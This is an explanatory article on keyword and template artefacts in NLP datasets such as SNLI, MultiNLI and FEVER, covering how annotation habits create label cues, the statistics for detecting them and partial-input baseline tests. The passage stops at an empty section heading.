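# Keyword and template artefacts in text classification: how to find them, test whether models use them, and repair them

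## What keyword and template artefacts are

A keyword or template artefact is a pattern that links the wording of texts to their labels because of how people built the dataset, not because of the task the dataset is meant for. In text classification, a program called a classifier learns from labelled texts to give each text one label from a fixed list. If a word appears often enough with one label, the classifier can learn to rely on that word instead of learning the task, and its test scores may still look excellent.

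The standard example comes from natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The right label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. One premise in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." As the contradiction, a crowd worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." A hypothesis can contain "not" without contradicting the premise, as "The woman is not alone" does, and "The woman is asleep" contradicts the premise without any negation. But negation words are so much more common in SNLI's contradictions than in its other hypotheses that a classifier can guess the label from them and usually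 be right.

In this example, "not" is the cue, the word that carries the artefact. Phrases, formats and sentence length can also be cues. A template is a sentence frame or prompt format that recurs across many examples. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had language models write their own versions of SNLI. In the roughly 134,000 training pairs from OpenAI's GPT-4, the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times, mostly as a stock way of contradicting the premise. A shortcut is a decision rule that a trained model bases on a cue instead of the text's meaning. An artefact is a property of the data, and a given model may never learn a shortcut from it.

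A word can predict a label without being an artefact, though the distinction is often hard to draw. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) looked at a dataset whose hypotheses follow templates such as "X was sentient". A classifier given only the hypotheses scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for always choosing the most common label. Part of that accuracy came from knowledge of the world, such as that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this knowledge from statistical accidents of the writing, though they still want to know which examples need the premise.

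### How the Stanford corpus acquired its artefacts

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which was built because existing inference datasets were too small to train neural networks. The researchers hired about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read the caption of a photograph without seeing the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The original captions became premises and the new ones hypotheses. This produced 570,152 labelled pairs, spread almost evenly over the three labels.

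The usual quality check found few problems. Bowman and colleagues had other workers relabel about a tenth of the pairs, and in 91.2% of those the majority label matched the one the writer had intended. But workers judge one pair at a time, so the bamboo-stick contradiction passes because its label is correct. An artefact only becomes visible when somebody compares thousands of hypotheses.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) made that comparison for SNLI and its successor, MultiNLI, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, had collected MultiNLI's 433,000 pairs in much the same way as SNLI's, but with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by how strongly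 they were associated with each label, using pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance predicts. The table shows some of these words beside the single worked example in SNLI's instructions, which used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Label | Example in the instructions | Words that went with the label in SNLI or MultiNLI |
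|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | animal, outdoors, outside, instrument, least, some, various |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | tall, sad, popular, first, favorite, most, because |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, cat |

Each group of words suggests how workers wrote that type of caption. For a true caption, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument", or replaced an exact number with "at least" or "some". For a caption that might be true, they added a plausible detail missing from the premise, such as a mood, a superlative or a purpose. In the neutral sentence for the bamboo seller, she sells sticks "to help provide for her family". For a false caption, they negated something. In one example from Gururangan and colleagues'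 poster for the study, an older man in a red cap is painting the Golden Gate Bridge, and the contradiction is "Nobody wears a cap." In another example on the poster, three racing dogs become three racing cats, which helps explain why "cat" is a contradiction word in a corpus full of dog photographs.

Hypothesis length was also correlated with the label in SNLI. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), whereas 60% of entailments had 7 or fewer. Some workers apparently wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only words that appeared in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradicting ones.

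Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the worked example had primed the workers. It contains both "animals" and "outdoors", it drops the number of dogs, and its neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". The example strikingly resembles the patterns in the workers' sentences, but this doesn't show that it caused them, because every worker saw it and there was no comparison group. Proebsting and Poliak's experiment adds some support. They gave SNLI's instructions, almost unchanged, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found traces of the example in what the models wrote. In Mistral's data, 99% of the 16,707 hypotheses with a capitalised "There" were entailments, as in "There are animals outdoors." *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, also lists "sitting" and "couch" among Mistral's contradiction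 words. However, language models are known to copy from their prompts, and crowd workers may not behave the same way.

Priming cannot explain the negations, because the example's contradiction, pets on a couch, has no negation in it. The pattern also recurred in MultiNLI, which used five different sets of instructions with their own examples. Williams and colleagues reported that 48% of the development pairs with a negation were contradictions, where an even spread would give about a third. They noted that their models might be using negation to predict the label. A likelier explanation for the negations is that annotators were saving effort. As Poliak and colleagues point out, the Flickr captions mostly describe activities, and the easiest way to contradict an activity is to say that the person is asleep or that nobody is there. Of the ten most common give-away words for contradiction on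 their SNLI list, three were about sleeping and four ("Nobody", "alone", "no", "empty") were what they call universal negation.

### How far the cues carry a classifier

To measure the effect of these artefacts, Gururangan and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on the hypotheses alone. fastText is a simple program that treats a text as a bag of words and two-word sequences and otherwise ignores order. The task makes no sense without the premise, so a classifier should do little better than always choosing the most common label. On SNLI it scored 67.0%, against 34.3% for that baseline. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% against 35.4% on the matched test set, which has the same genres as the training data, and 52.3% against 35.2% on the mismatched set, which has different ones. In parallel work, Poliak and colleagues got 69.0% on SNLI with a hypothesis-only neural network.

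The accuracy of about two thirds on SNLI includes lucky guesses, since random guessing would get one example in three right. Without those guesses, cues are enough to label roughly half of the examples, which is a lot for a classifier that was never given the premise. MultiNLI's lower score may be due to its mix of genres, which makes the workers' habits less likely to show up as the same few words.

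A cue can also be a strong sign of a label yet appear in few examples. In the third of SNLI's training data that Proebsting and Poliak used for comparison, "Nobody" occurred in only 592 hypotheses, but 93% of those were contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues likewise found that even the most telling words on their lists were not very frequent, so the 67% must come from many small habits combined. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, a 2026 paper, reports that the top contradiction features of a hypothesis-only model of SNLI were still negations: "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The model's average confidence was 0.84 for contradiction, 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment.

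To investigate whether the leading NLI models of 2018 also relied on clues in the hypothesis, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set. They put examples that fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone into an "easy" subset and the rest into a "hard" one. They then trained three high-performing models in the normal way, with premises, and scored them on both subsets. The best, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on the easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. The other two models had gaps between easy and hard examples that were at least as wide.

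Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts and that the field had overestimated its progress. The second conclusion seems right, since DIIN scored 86.5% overall but only 72.7% on the large group of hard examples, which fastText had misclassified using the hypothesis alone. The first conclusion is less certain. DIIN's accuracy on the hard examples was still about twice what guessing would give, so it must have been making real use of the premises. It probably used the cues too, but a gap in accuracy between easy and hard examples cannot show how much, because the hard examples may be hard for other reasons as well.

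### Lay and expert writers

If the artefacts come from the habits of hurried writers, different writers with different instructions should leave fewer of them. *IndoNLI* (Mahendra, Aji and colleagues, 2021) allows a comparison because its roughly 18,000 Indonesian pairs came from two groups. The lay writers were 27 volunteer computer science students, who each wrote six hypotheses for each of 100 to 120 premises, or at least 600 sentences per student. The experts were five of the paper's authors, each with at least seven years in language processing. They also had to tag every pair with the kind of reasoning it required (numbers, idioms, time, common sense and so on) and spread their pairs over those kinds.

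Mahendra and colleagues class all three of the top contradiction words in the lay data as negations: *bukan* and *tidak*, which they gloss as "no", and *apapun*, "anything". Only one of the top three in the expert data, *tidak*, is a negation. It was also a weaker cue there, since 62% of the expert hypotheses containing it were contradictions (205 of 329), compared with 80% of the lay ones (2,319 of 2,905). A hypothesis-only classifier built on the multilingual model XLM-R scored 59.8% on the lay test set and 46.0% on the expert one, compared with 36.7% and 34.9% for always choosing the most common label.

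This suggests that much of the link between negation and contradiction comes from the writing conditions, since both groups worked in the same language on the same task. The students were not paid crowd workers, so the habit can arise without piece rates; having several hundred sentences to write may be enough. These results do not show that expertise is the remedy, because the experts differed from the students in both training and instructions and were trying to write a difficult test. IndoNLI cannot separate the effects of these differences. The artefact also remained, since 62% is still nearly twice what an even split across the labels would give. Some of that may reflect how people ordinarily contradict each other.

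The classifier scores need more caution than the word counts. Mahendra and colleagues trained only on lay examples, and they note that the expert set may have its own artefacts, which such a classifier could not have learned. Results from changing only the instructions are equally unclear. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports lower hypothesis-only scores for several new writing protocols than for the standard one, but concedes that the new data may just be worse.

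### Why training rewards a shortcut

Training adjusts a classifier to lower its loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the training labels. The usual loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A classifier that has learned nothing gives each of the three NLI labels a probability of 1/3, for a loss of about 1.10. Suppose it then learns to give contradiction a probability of 0.93 whenever the hypothesis contains "Nobody", and to split the rest equally between the other two labels. Because 93% of such hypotheses in SNLI are contradictions, its average loss on them falls to about 0.30 without any use of the premise.

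After that, most of these examples change the classifier very little. With this loss, the correction an example makes to the classifier's output shrinks as the predicted probability approaches 1, and for the typical "Nobody" sentence that probability has risen from 0.33 to 0.93. The exceptions, such as an entailment containing "Nobody", still produce large corrections, but there are very few of them. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts only 1,521 entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in one MultiNLI training set of 206,175 pairs. A model could get all of those wrong and lose less than one percentage point of training accuracy.

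An ordinary test set does not expose the problem, because it normally comes from the same source as the training set. In SNLI, the same pool of workers wrote the training and test hypotheses under the same instructions, so the cue predicts the same label in both. Using the shortcut does not lower a model's score on such a test, and often raises it.

A model that relies on an artefact makes mistakes once the link between cue and label changes. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with an artificial cue in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. They took short texts labelled with one of four emotions, removed the word "honestly", and then inserted it at rates that depended on the label: never in neutral texts, in a third of those labelled amusement, in two thirds of those labelled joy, and in all those labelled excitement. BERT, a small language model that they trained on these texts,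 scored 91.4% on a test set with the same pattern but 20.3% on one with the pattern reversed. The first test alone would not have revealed the problem. Few natural cues are as regular as this one, and a complete reversal is the worst case, so we can't infer much about everyday use from the size of the drop.

The same mechanism can affect tasks other than inference. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which texts that mention gender or race often carry the label "toxic", so a moderation classifier can learn to flag the mention itself. A classifier that separates safe from harmful prompts can similarly learn to rely on sentence form if the harmless prompts in its training data are mostly questions and the harmful ones mostly commands. Preference data, in which people or models mark one of two responses to a prompt as the better, can contain an artefact if the chosen responses often open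 with the same apology. A model trained on such pairs may then reward the apology regardless of what follows.

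## Counting words against labels

The simplest way to look for artefacts is to count how often each word occurs with each label, and to check whether the counts differ from what chance would give. An auditor can do this before anyone has trained a model on the data. There are five steps:

1. Choose the units to count: words, short sequences of words, or patterns written as code.
2. For each unit and each label, sort the examples into a two-by-two table, according to whether they contain the unit and whether they have the label.
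3. Rank the pairs of unit and label by a measure of association.
4. Correct for the number of pairs, because in a long list some will look associated by luck.
5. Repeat the test on examples that played no part in the earlier steps.

Counting produces a list of words and patterns that are associated with a label. The list does not show which of them are artefacts, and researchers disagree about how to decide.

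### Choosing the units

Most audits start with single words, as Gururangan and colleagues did. Single words are easy to count, but some cues exist only in combinations of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give the example of a training set of four short texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so word counts show no association with either label. A classifier could get all four texts right by memorising the word pairs, but it would then misread "not very good" as positive.

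Counting sequences of two words, called bigrams, deals with that case. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open. The bigrams most strongly associated with refuted claims included "did not", "refused to" and "yet to". Neither "yet" nor "to" is a negation, but 90% of the uses of "yet to" in the training set were in refuted claims. Longer sequences would catch more such phrases, but they are far more numerous and each is rarer, so the auditor has more tests to run and less data for each.

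Counting word sequences cannot show that a hypothesis is long or that it repeats most of the premise. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) therefore count patterns written as short pieces of code that return true or false for any example. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4o small batches of MultiNLI pairs without the labels and had it propose patterns that recurred in them. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code against GPT-4o's descriptions. Removing faulty code and near-duplicates left 172 of the 625 proposed patterns. One of these matches pairs whose hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise, and 60% of the pairs it matched were neutral.

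Another advantage of code is that anyone can check what it counts. *UNMASK* describes one pattern as "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, but its code also accepts "all" and "none". The code splits the text at spaces and looks for exact lower-case matches, so unless someone has cleaned the text beforehand, it will miss a "No" at the start of a sentence and a "none" before a full stop.

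### Four measures and a worked example

A much more common pattern from the same study matches any hypothesis containing one of 21 negation words, from "not" to "mustn't". Ravuru and Srivastava report a coverage of 0.316 for it, meaning 31.6% of contradictions contain it, and a precision of 0.53, meaning 53% of the pairs containing it are contradictions. The always/never pattern has a coverage of only 0.010 but a precision of 0.83.

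In a set of 3,000 pairs with 1,000 for each label, those rates would give the following counts. The counts are reconstructed from rounded figures, so results computed from them can differ slightly from the published ones.

| | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in the hypothesis | 316 | 280 | 596 |
| No negation in the hypothesis | 684 | 1,720 | 2,404 |
| Always/never pattern | 10 | 2 | 12 |
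| No always/never pattern | 990 | 1,998 | 2,988 |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Gururangan and colleagues used for their word lists, is the logarithm of a ratio:

PMI = ln [ p(pattern, label) / ( p(pattern) × p(label) ) ] = ln [ p(label | pattern) / p(label) ]

Here p(label | pattern) is the share of examples with the pattern that have the label, or the pattern's precision. For negation that share is 316/596, or 0.53, while contradictions make up 0.33 of all examples, so PMI is ln 1.59, or 0.46. For the always/never pattern, PMI is ln 2.5, or 0.92. With three equally common labels, the maximum PMI is ln 3, or 1.10. Any word that occurs only once reaches this maximum, so a raw PMI ranking starts with a long run of rare words.

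Gururangan and colleagues dealt with rare words by smoothing, which means adding a constant (100 in their case) to every count before calculating PMI. If each combination of pattern and label in the worked example gets an extra 100, the always/never pattern goes from 10 contradictions in 12 hits to 110 in 312, and its PMI drops from 0.92 to 0.06. Negation goes from 316 in 596 to 416 in 896, and its PMI drops only from 0.46 to 0.33, so it now ranks above always/never. Adding 100 has a drastic effect on a set of 3,000 examples but a much milder one on SNLI, which has hundreds of thousands. An auditor who uses smoothing should report the constant, since it acts as a hidden frequency threshold.

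The odds ratio divides the odds of the label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. With negation, the odds of contradiction are 316 to 280; without it, they are 684 to 1,720. The ratio is 2.8, or 2.86 in the published figures. For the always/never pattern it is about 10. (If one of the four counts is zero, the ratio becomes zero or infinite, and the usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count.)

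Unlike PMI, the odds ratio also uses the examples without the pattern, which matters when a pattern is very common. One *UNMASK* pattern matches pairs whose premise and hypothesis share more than two words. It matches 88.5% of entailments but also most other pairs, and only 39% of its matches are entailments. That gives a PMI of about 0.16, a third of the value for negation. But its published odds ratio is 3.49, higher than negation's, because pairs with less overlap are rarely entailments.

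Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the share of all examples that have both the pattern and the label:

LMI = p(pattern, label) × PMI

LMI is 316/3,000 × 0.46, or 0.049, for negation and 0.003 for the always/never pattern. Schuster and colleagues chose LMI because they wanted cues that were frequent as well as strongly tied to a label. However, it can also rank common phrases highly when their link to a label is weak. In their FEVER list for refuted claims, "to be" came eighth, just above "unable to", although refuted claims accounted for only 50% of the uses of "to be" and 88% of those of "unable to". They also divided by the number of n-grams in the dataset instead of the number of examples, which makes all the values much smaller, so LMI ranks are easier to compare between audits than LMI values.

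The z-statistic expresses the difference between the observed share and the expected one in standard errors:

z = ( p̂ − p₀ ) / √( p₀ (1 − p₀) / n )

In this formula, p̂ is the share of the pattern's hits that have the label, p₀ is the share expected if the pattern carried no information about the label, and n is the number of hits. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed z as a test for artefacts because it combines how strongly a pattern is linked to a label and how often the pattern occurs. With p₀ at one third, z is about 10 for negation and 3.7 for the always/never pattern.

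| Measure | Negation in the hypothesis | Always/never pattern | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI (natural logarithm) | 0.46 | 0.92 | Always/never |
| Odds ratio | 2.8 | 10 | Always/never |
| LMI | 0.049 | 0.003 | Negation |
| z | 10 | 3.7 | Negation |

Both orders are valid. PMI and the odds ratio measure how strongly a pattern and a label are associated, LMI also accounts for how often they occur together in the dataset, and z indicates how unlikely the link would be by chance. Someone who suspects that cues are inflating a test score should look first at the common ones. Rare, strong cues matter more if the concern is confident mistakes on unusual inputs. It is best to report the raw counts with at least one measure from each side of the table.

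Ravuru and Srivastava ranked their patterns by an average of coverage, precision and the rescaled logarithm of the odds ratio. Of the ten patterns they kept, always/never ranked first and negation eighth, yet both models they tested relied on negation and neither relied on always/never.

### Ruling out chance

With 172 patterns and three labels, Ravuru and Srivastava had 516 pairs to test. At the usual 5% level, about 26 of these would appear significant even if no pattern were related to any label. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a pair passes only if its p-value (the probability of a link at least that strong arising by chance) is below about 0.0001. This keeps the risk of even one false hit under 5%, but it also misses many real links.

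Ravuru and Srivastava used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k/516, where k is its position in the list, and accepts every pair up to that point. This is meant to keep false hits to no more than 5% of the accepted pairs on average.

The choice of correction would determine whether the always/never pattern in the worked example passes. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a table at least this uneven would be by chance, given its row and column totals, gives a p-value of about 0.0005 for 10 contradictions in 12 hits. That is too high to pass under Bonferroni but low enough to pass in *UNMASK*, where the largest passing p-value was about 0.004. An exact test is also safer than z with so few hits. The pattern's z of 3.7 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0001,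 which is several times too small because the z-test relies on an approximation that needs larger counts.

Gardner and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction to all 28,000 words in SNLI at a 1% significance level, so a word needs a z-score of about 5 to pass. By their formula, a word that occurs 100 times passes if 57% of its occurrences have the same label. A word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%, barely more than the expected third. A word that occurs 12 times cannot pass, even if all 12 occurrences have the same label.

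This explains why their results look different from a PMI list. The words with the highest z for neutral were "for" and "to", and the top word for entailment was "there". Each is so common that even a small deviation gives it a high z, and none would come near the top of a PMI ranking. They fit the example in SNLI's instructions, which contains "There are" and "to catch a stick". But a tiny p-value can go with a weak association between word and label, so an auditor should always report the effect size with it.

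Collecting more data in the same way does not solve the problem. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of a biased writer. Suppose two labels are equally likely, and whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, the writer discards the example with probability r and starts again. For every example with the "right" label, 1 − r examples with the wrong one survive, so the share with the right label is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, that share is 67%, however large the dataset. The standard error shrinks as the dataset grows, so weaker biases become statistically significant. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words in a random 24% sample of SNLI's training data than in the full set.

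For the same reason, a count of significant words is weak evidence of which of two datasets is cleaner unless they are the same size. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* took this precaution when comparing PMI, using about 3,000 training examples per dataset.

If the labels are not equally common, p₀ has to change. In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) audited about 5,000 statements of everyday knowledge, 22% of which experts had judged plausible. They set p₀ to each label's share of the dataset and ignored words with fewer than 20 occurrences. Had they used one half, ordinary words would have looked like strong signs of "implausible" because 78% of the statements had that label.

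All these tests assume that the observations are independent, which is rarely quite true. Gardner and colleagues counted each appearance of a word separately, so a sentence with two uses of "the" was counted twice. Recording only whether a word is present avoids this. A harder problem is that one person may have written hundreds of the examples, so a personal habit can look like a property of the whole dataset. Both problems make p-values too small. If the data include the writers' identities, the auditor can check whether a word is still significantly associated with a label after removing the most prolific writers' examples.

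The last safeguard is replication. Ravuru and Srivastava set aside 30% of their 5,000 pairs and kept a pattern only if it was significant, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, in both parts. The strength of this check depends on how many hits fall in the smaller part. The top-ranked pattern in *UNMASK* appears in 1% of the roughly 500 contradictions there, or about five, and its precision of 0.83 implies about six hits in total. It therefore seems to have been confirmed by five contradictions out of six hits. An exact test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.018, the same as the published one. If one of the five had carried another label, the odds ratio would have fallen from about 10 to about 4, the p-value would have risen to about 0.10, and the pattern would have failed.

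The evidence for the FEVER bigrams is stronger. Schuster and colleagues took the ten that ranked highest in the training set and checked them in the development set, where 65% to 97% of each bigram's uses were in refuted claims. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation. The bigrams could still reflect a real feature of the task rather than an artefact, since both carry over to data collected in the same way.

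### Which hits are artefacts

Schwartz and Stanovsky found that researchers use "spurious correlation" in at least three senses: a link between a feature and a label that exists for no good reason, a link that fails in new contexts, and any link between a single word and a label. The last and broadest sense comes from Gardner and colleagues, who assume that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should by itself make any label more likely than another. This "competency assumption" is the basis for the z-test's null hypothesis. In SNLI, it implies that each label should have a probability of one third whatever word the hypothesis contains, so p₀ is one third. A high z is evidence that the dataset departs from this ideal, but it is evidence of an artefact only if one accepts the ideal.

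The argument for the assumption is that a word's meaning in a text depends on how it combines with other words. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and does not judge a film review on that word alone. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that "amazing" is more common in positive reviews, and that a system built to sort reviews accurately should use this. They are concerned with tests of understanding, where such a word lets a model give the right label without understanding the review.

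Gardner and colleagues also allow an exception. In a separate analysis, they looked at whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". After "have", a phrase beginning with "of" almost always belongs to the noun. They do not count this correlation as an artefact, because English grammar almost entirely determines the answer. If grammar can justify a correlation, it is hard to see why the meaning of a word cannot.

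This objection is strongest for sentiment classification. In the IMDB film reviews that Ravuru and Srivastava examined, 82% of those containing "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful" were positive, with an odds ratio of 5.3. All ten patterns they kept for IMDB had higher odds ratios than negation has in MultiNLI, so under the competency assumption "excellent" would be a worse artefact than "not". Ravuru and Srivastava reply that sentiment words correlate with the label because "they are what the task measures". Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some correlations are knowledge a model ought to have, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift. Readers use such knowledge when the text doesn't give the answer.

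Real signals can crowd artefacts out of the top of a list. Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by PMI in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, and the top ten were all insults. None was a term for a religious, ethnic or other identity group, although such terms are a well-known source of false alarms. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) looked for numerical ratings such as "8/10", which some IMDB reviewers put in their text. Only one of the top five words by PMI was such a rating. The ranking based on Gardner and colleagues' test had none in the top five, though it had some in the top ten.

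Pezeshkpour and colleagues call a feature an artefact if it correlates with the label in the dataset but would not do so in the target distribution, meaning a perfect sample of the intended task. The word "excellent" is not an artefact under this definition, because it would go with positive reviews in any fair sample. The definition also means that whether a feature is an artefact depends on the task. They count ratings as an artefact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from free text, presumably text that does not state the answer. A company that only wants to sort its reviews might be happy to use the ratings.

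Nobody has the ideal sample, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues call hypothetical. As a stand-in, they suggest having well-trained annotators label examples from the source on which the classifier will be used. Negation in NLI is also hard to classify under this definition. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. If that is right, negation is an artefact by this definition. But people use "not" to contradict each other, so some correlation would probably remain even in an ideal sample. It seems more sensible to compare how strong the correlation is in the two distributions than to ask whether it exists.

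Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two properties that these definitions tend to conflate. A word is informative if it predicts the label in the data. The label is invariant to a word if replacing the word would not change the correct label. His toy sentences about food each have a subject, a linking phrase and a description, such as "the pizza", "turned out to be", "crispy and delicious". Suppose the reviewers like pizza, so that 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. Then "pizza" is informative, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change whether a sentence is positive.

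A word can also affect the label without predicting it. Suppose half of the positive sentences contain "was great" and half contain "wasn't disappointing", while the negative ones are evenly divided between "was disappointing" and "wasn't great". Neither "wasn't" nor "great" predicts the label, so a z-test would flag neither, yet changing either one reverses the meaning. Eisenstein shows that this balance needs exact proportions, which get harder to satisfy as the grammar grows, so almost every word in real data will be informative to some degree. He concludes that the correlations worth removing are those where a word is informative even though changing it wouldn't change the label, and that finding them requires knowledge of the task because counts only measure informativeness.

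"Pizza" is an artefact by this standard and "excellent" is not. Negation in NLI is harder to classify, because removing "not" from a hypothesis often changes the correct label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) address this case in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* with two probabilities. For a given word and label, the probability of necessity is the chance that an example with that label would lose it if another fitting word replaced the given one. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label would give it that label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a good classifier should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. For the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction only because of the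 "not". A classifier therefore has to use the word, but only together with the rest of the example.

This conflicts with Ravuru and Srivastava, who defend their treatment of sentiment by saying that in NLI, negation is logically independent of the relation between the sentences. That is true only of the hypothesis by itself, since a negated sentence can follow from one premise and contradict another. Within a given pair, negation helps determine the answer. Joshi and colleagues point out that negation correlates with contradiction partly because of its meaning and partly because crowd workers tended to negate the premise. Only the second cause is an artefact, so an auditor has to estimate how much of the correlation for "not" goes beyond what its meaning explains.

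### Questions for each hit

An auditor can do much of this sorting by asking the same few questions about every word or pattern on the list, though there is no formula for it.

- What does the pattern really match? Read a few dozen of the hits, including some with other labels, because the code or the tokeniser may be catching something unexpected.
- How many examples does the result rest on? If one or two different labels would overturn it, treat it as a lead to follow up with more data.
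- Is it a by-product of another hit? Six of the ten patterns that *UNMASK* kept for MultiNLI are variations on negative or absolute words in contradictions. Counting again in the examples that lack the stronger pattern shows whether the weaker one adds anything.
- Would the correct label change if another fitting word took its place? Try this on several examples, since the answer can vary. Joshi and colleagues mention the premise "The woman was happy" with a hypothesis in which she angrily remarks that something "will not work". That is a contradiction with or without the "not".
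- Would adding it to examples with other labels give them this label? Adding "the movie is brilliant" to a lukewarm review may well make it positive. Adding "not" to a hypothesis picked at random often will not produce a contradiction.
- Does the link hold in the texts that the classifier will meet in use? Even a few hundred examples from that source, labelled with care, allow a rough comparison for the more common cues.
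- Which step in making the dataset could have produced it? Likely candidates are a worked example in the instructions, a habit of a few writers, or a source that supplied most of one label. Where the records exist, split the counts by writer and by source. A link that appears in only one part of the data probably comes from how that part was made.

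## Predicting the label from part of the input

Counting finds cues one at a time, but it does not show how accurate a classifier could be if it used all of them together. A partial-input test measures this. The auditor removes a part of each example that people would need for the task, trains a classifier on the rest, and compares its accuracy with the accuracy of always choosing the most common label (the majority class). If the classifier does clearly better, some of the labels can be predicted from the remaining part alone. Gururangan and colleagues' 67% accuracy on SNLI came from such a test, which used only the hypotheses.

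Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, divide the procedure into four steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

This tests the data because the model is trained from scratch. A model trained on complete examples may behave oddly when the premise is removed, so its score would reflect that behaviour as well as the cues.

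### What each variant leaves intact

| Variant | What the classifier still has | What can produce a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | The hypothesis, with its word order and length | Writers' habits, or general knowledge that makes some hypotheses likelier than others |
| Claim only | The claim, without the evidence | Writers' habits, or knowing whether the claim is true |
| Response without prompt | The response or the answer options | Stock phrases and length, real quality or harm in the response, or a good guess at the prompt |
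| Shuffled words | The vocabulary and length, without word order | Cues that are single words, or a task for which vocabulary really is enough |

*Beyond Leaderboards*, a 2020 survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI data, counts shuffling words as a partial-input method because it removes information, just as deleting the premise does. Whether a high score on shuffled text is suspicious depends on the task. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) shuffled the words in the test sentences of several standard tasks. Models kept most of their performance on sentiment, where a word like "superb" is informative in any position, and lost the most on judging whether sentences were grammatical.

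Results on responses without prompts are the hardest to interpret, because a classifier can do well for legitimate reasons. A garbled or abusive response, for example, is bad whatever the prompt was. Multiple-choice tests raise a similar difficulty. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 large language models the answer options without the question. All scored well above random guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

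Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but in more, it recalled facts, eliminated false options or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of traces with correct answers and 9% of those with wrong answers. The models may have seen some of these questions in training, and a written trace need not reflect how a model reached its answer. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that every correct answer given without the question reveals a flaw in the data.

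### Warrants without an argument

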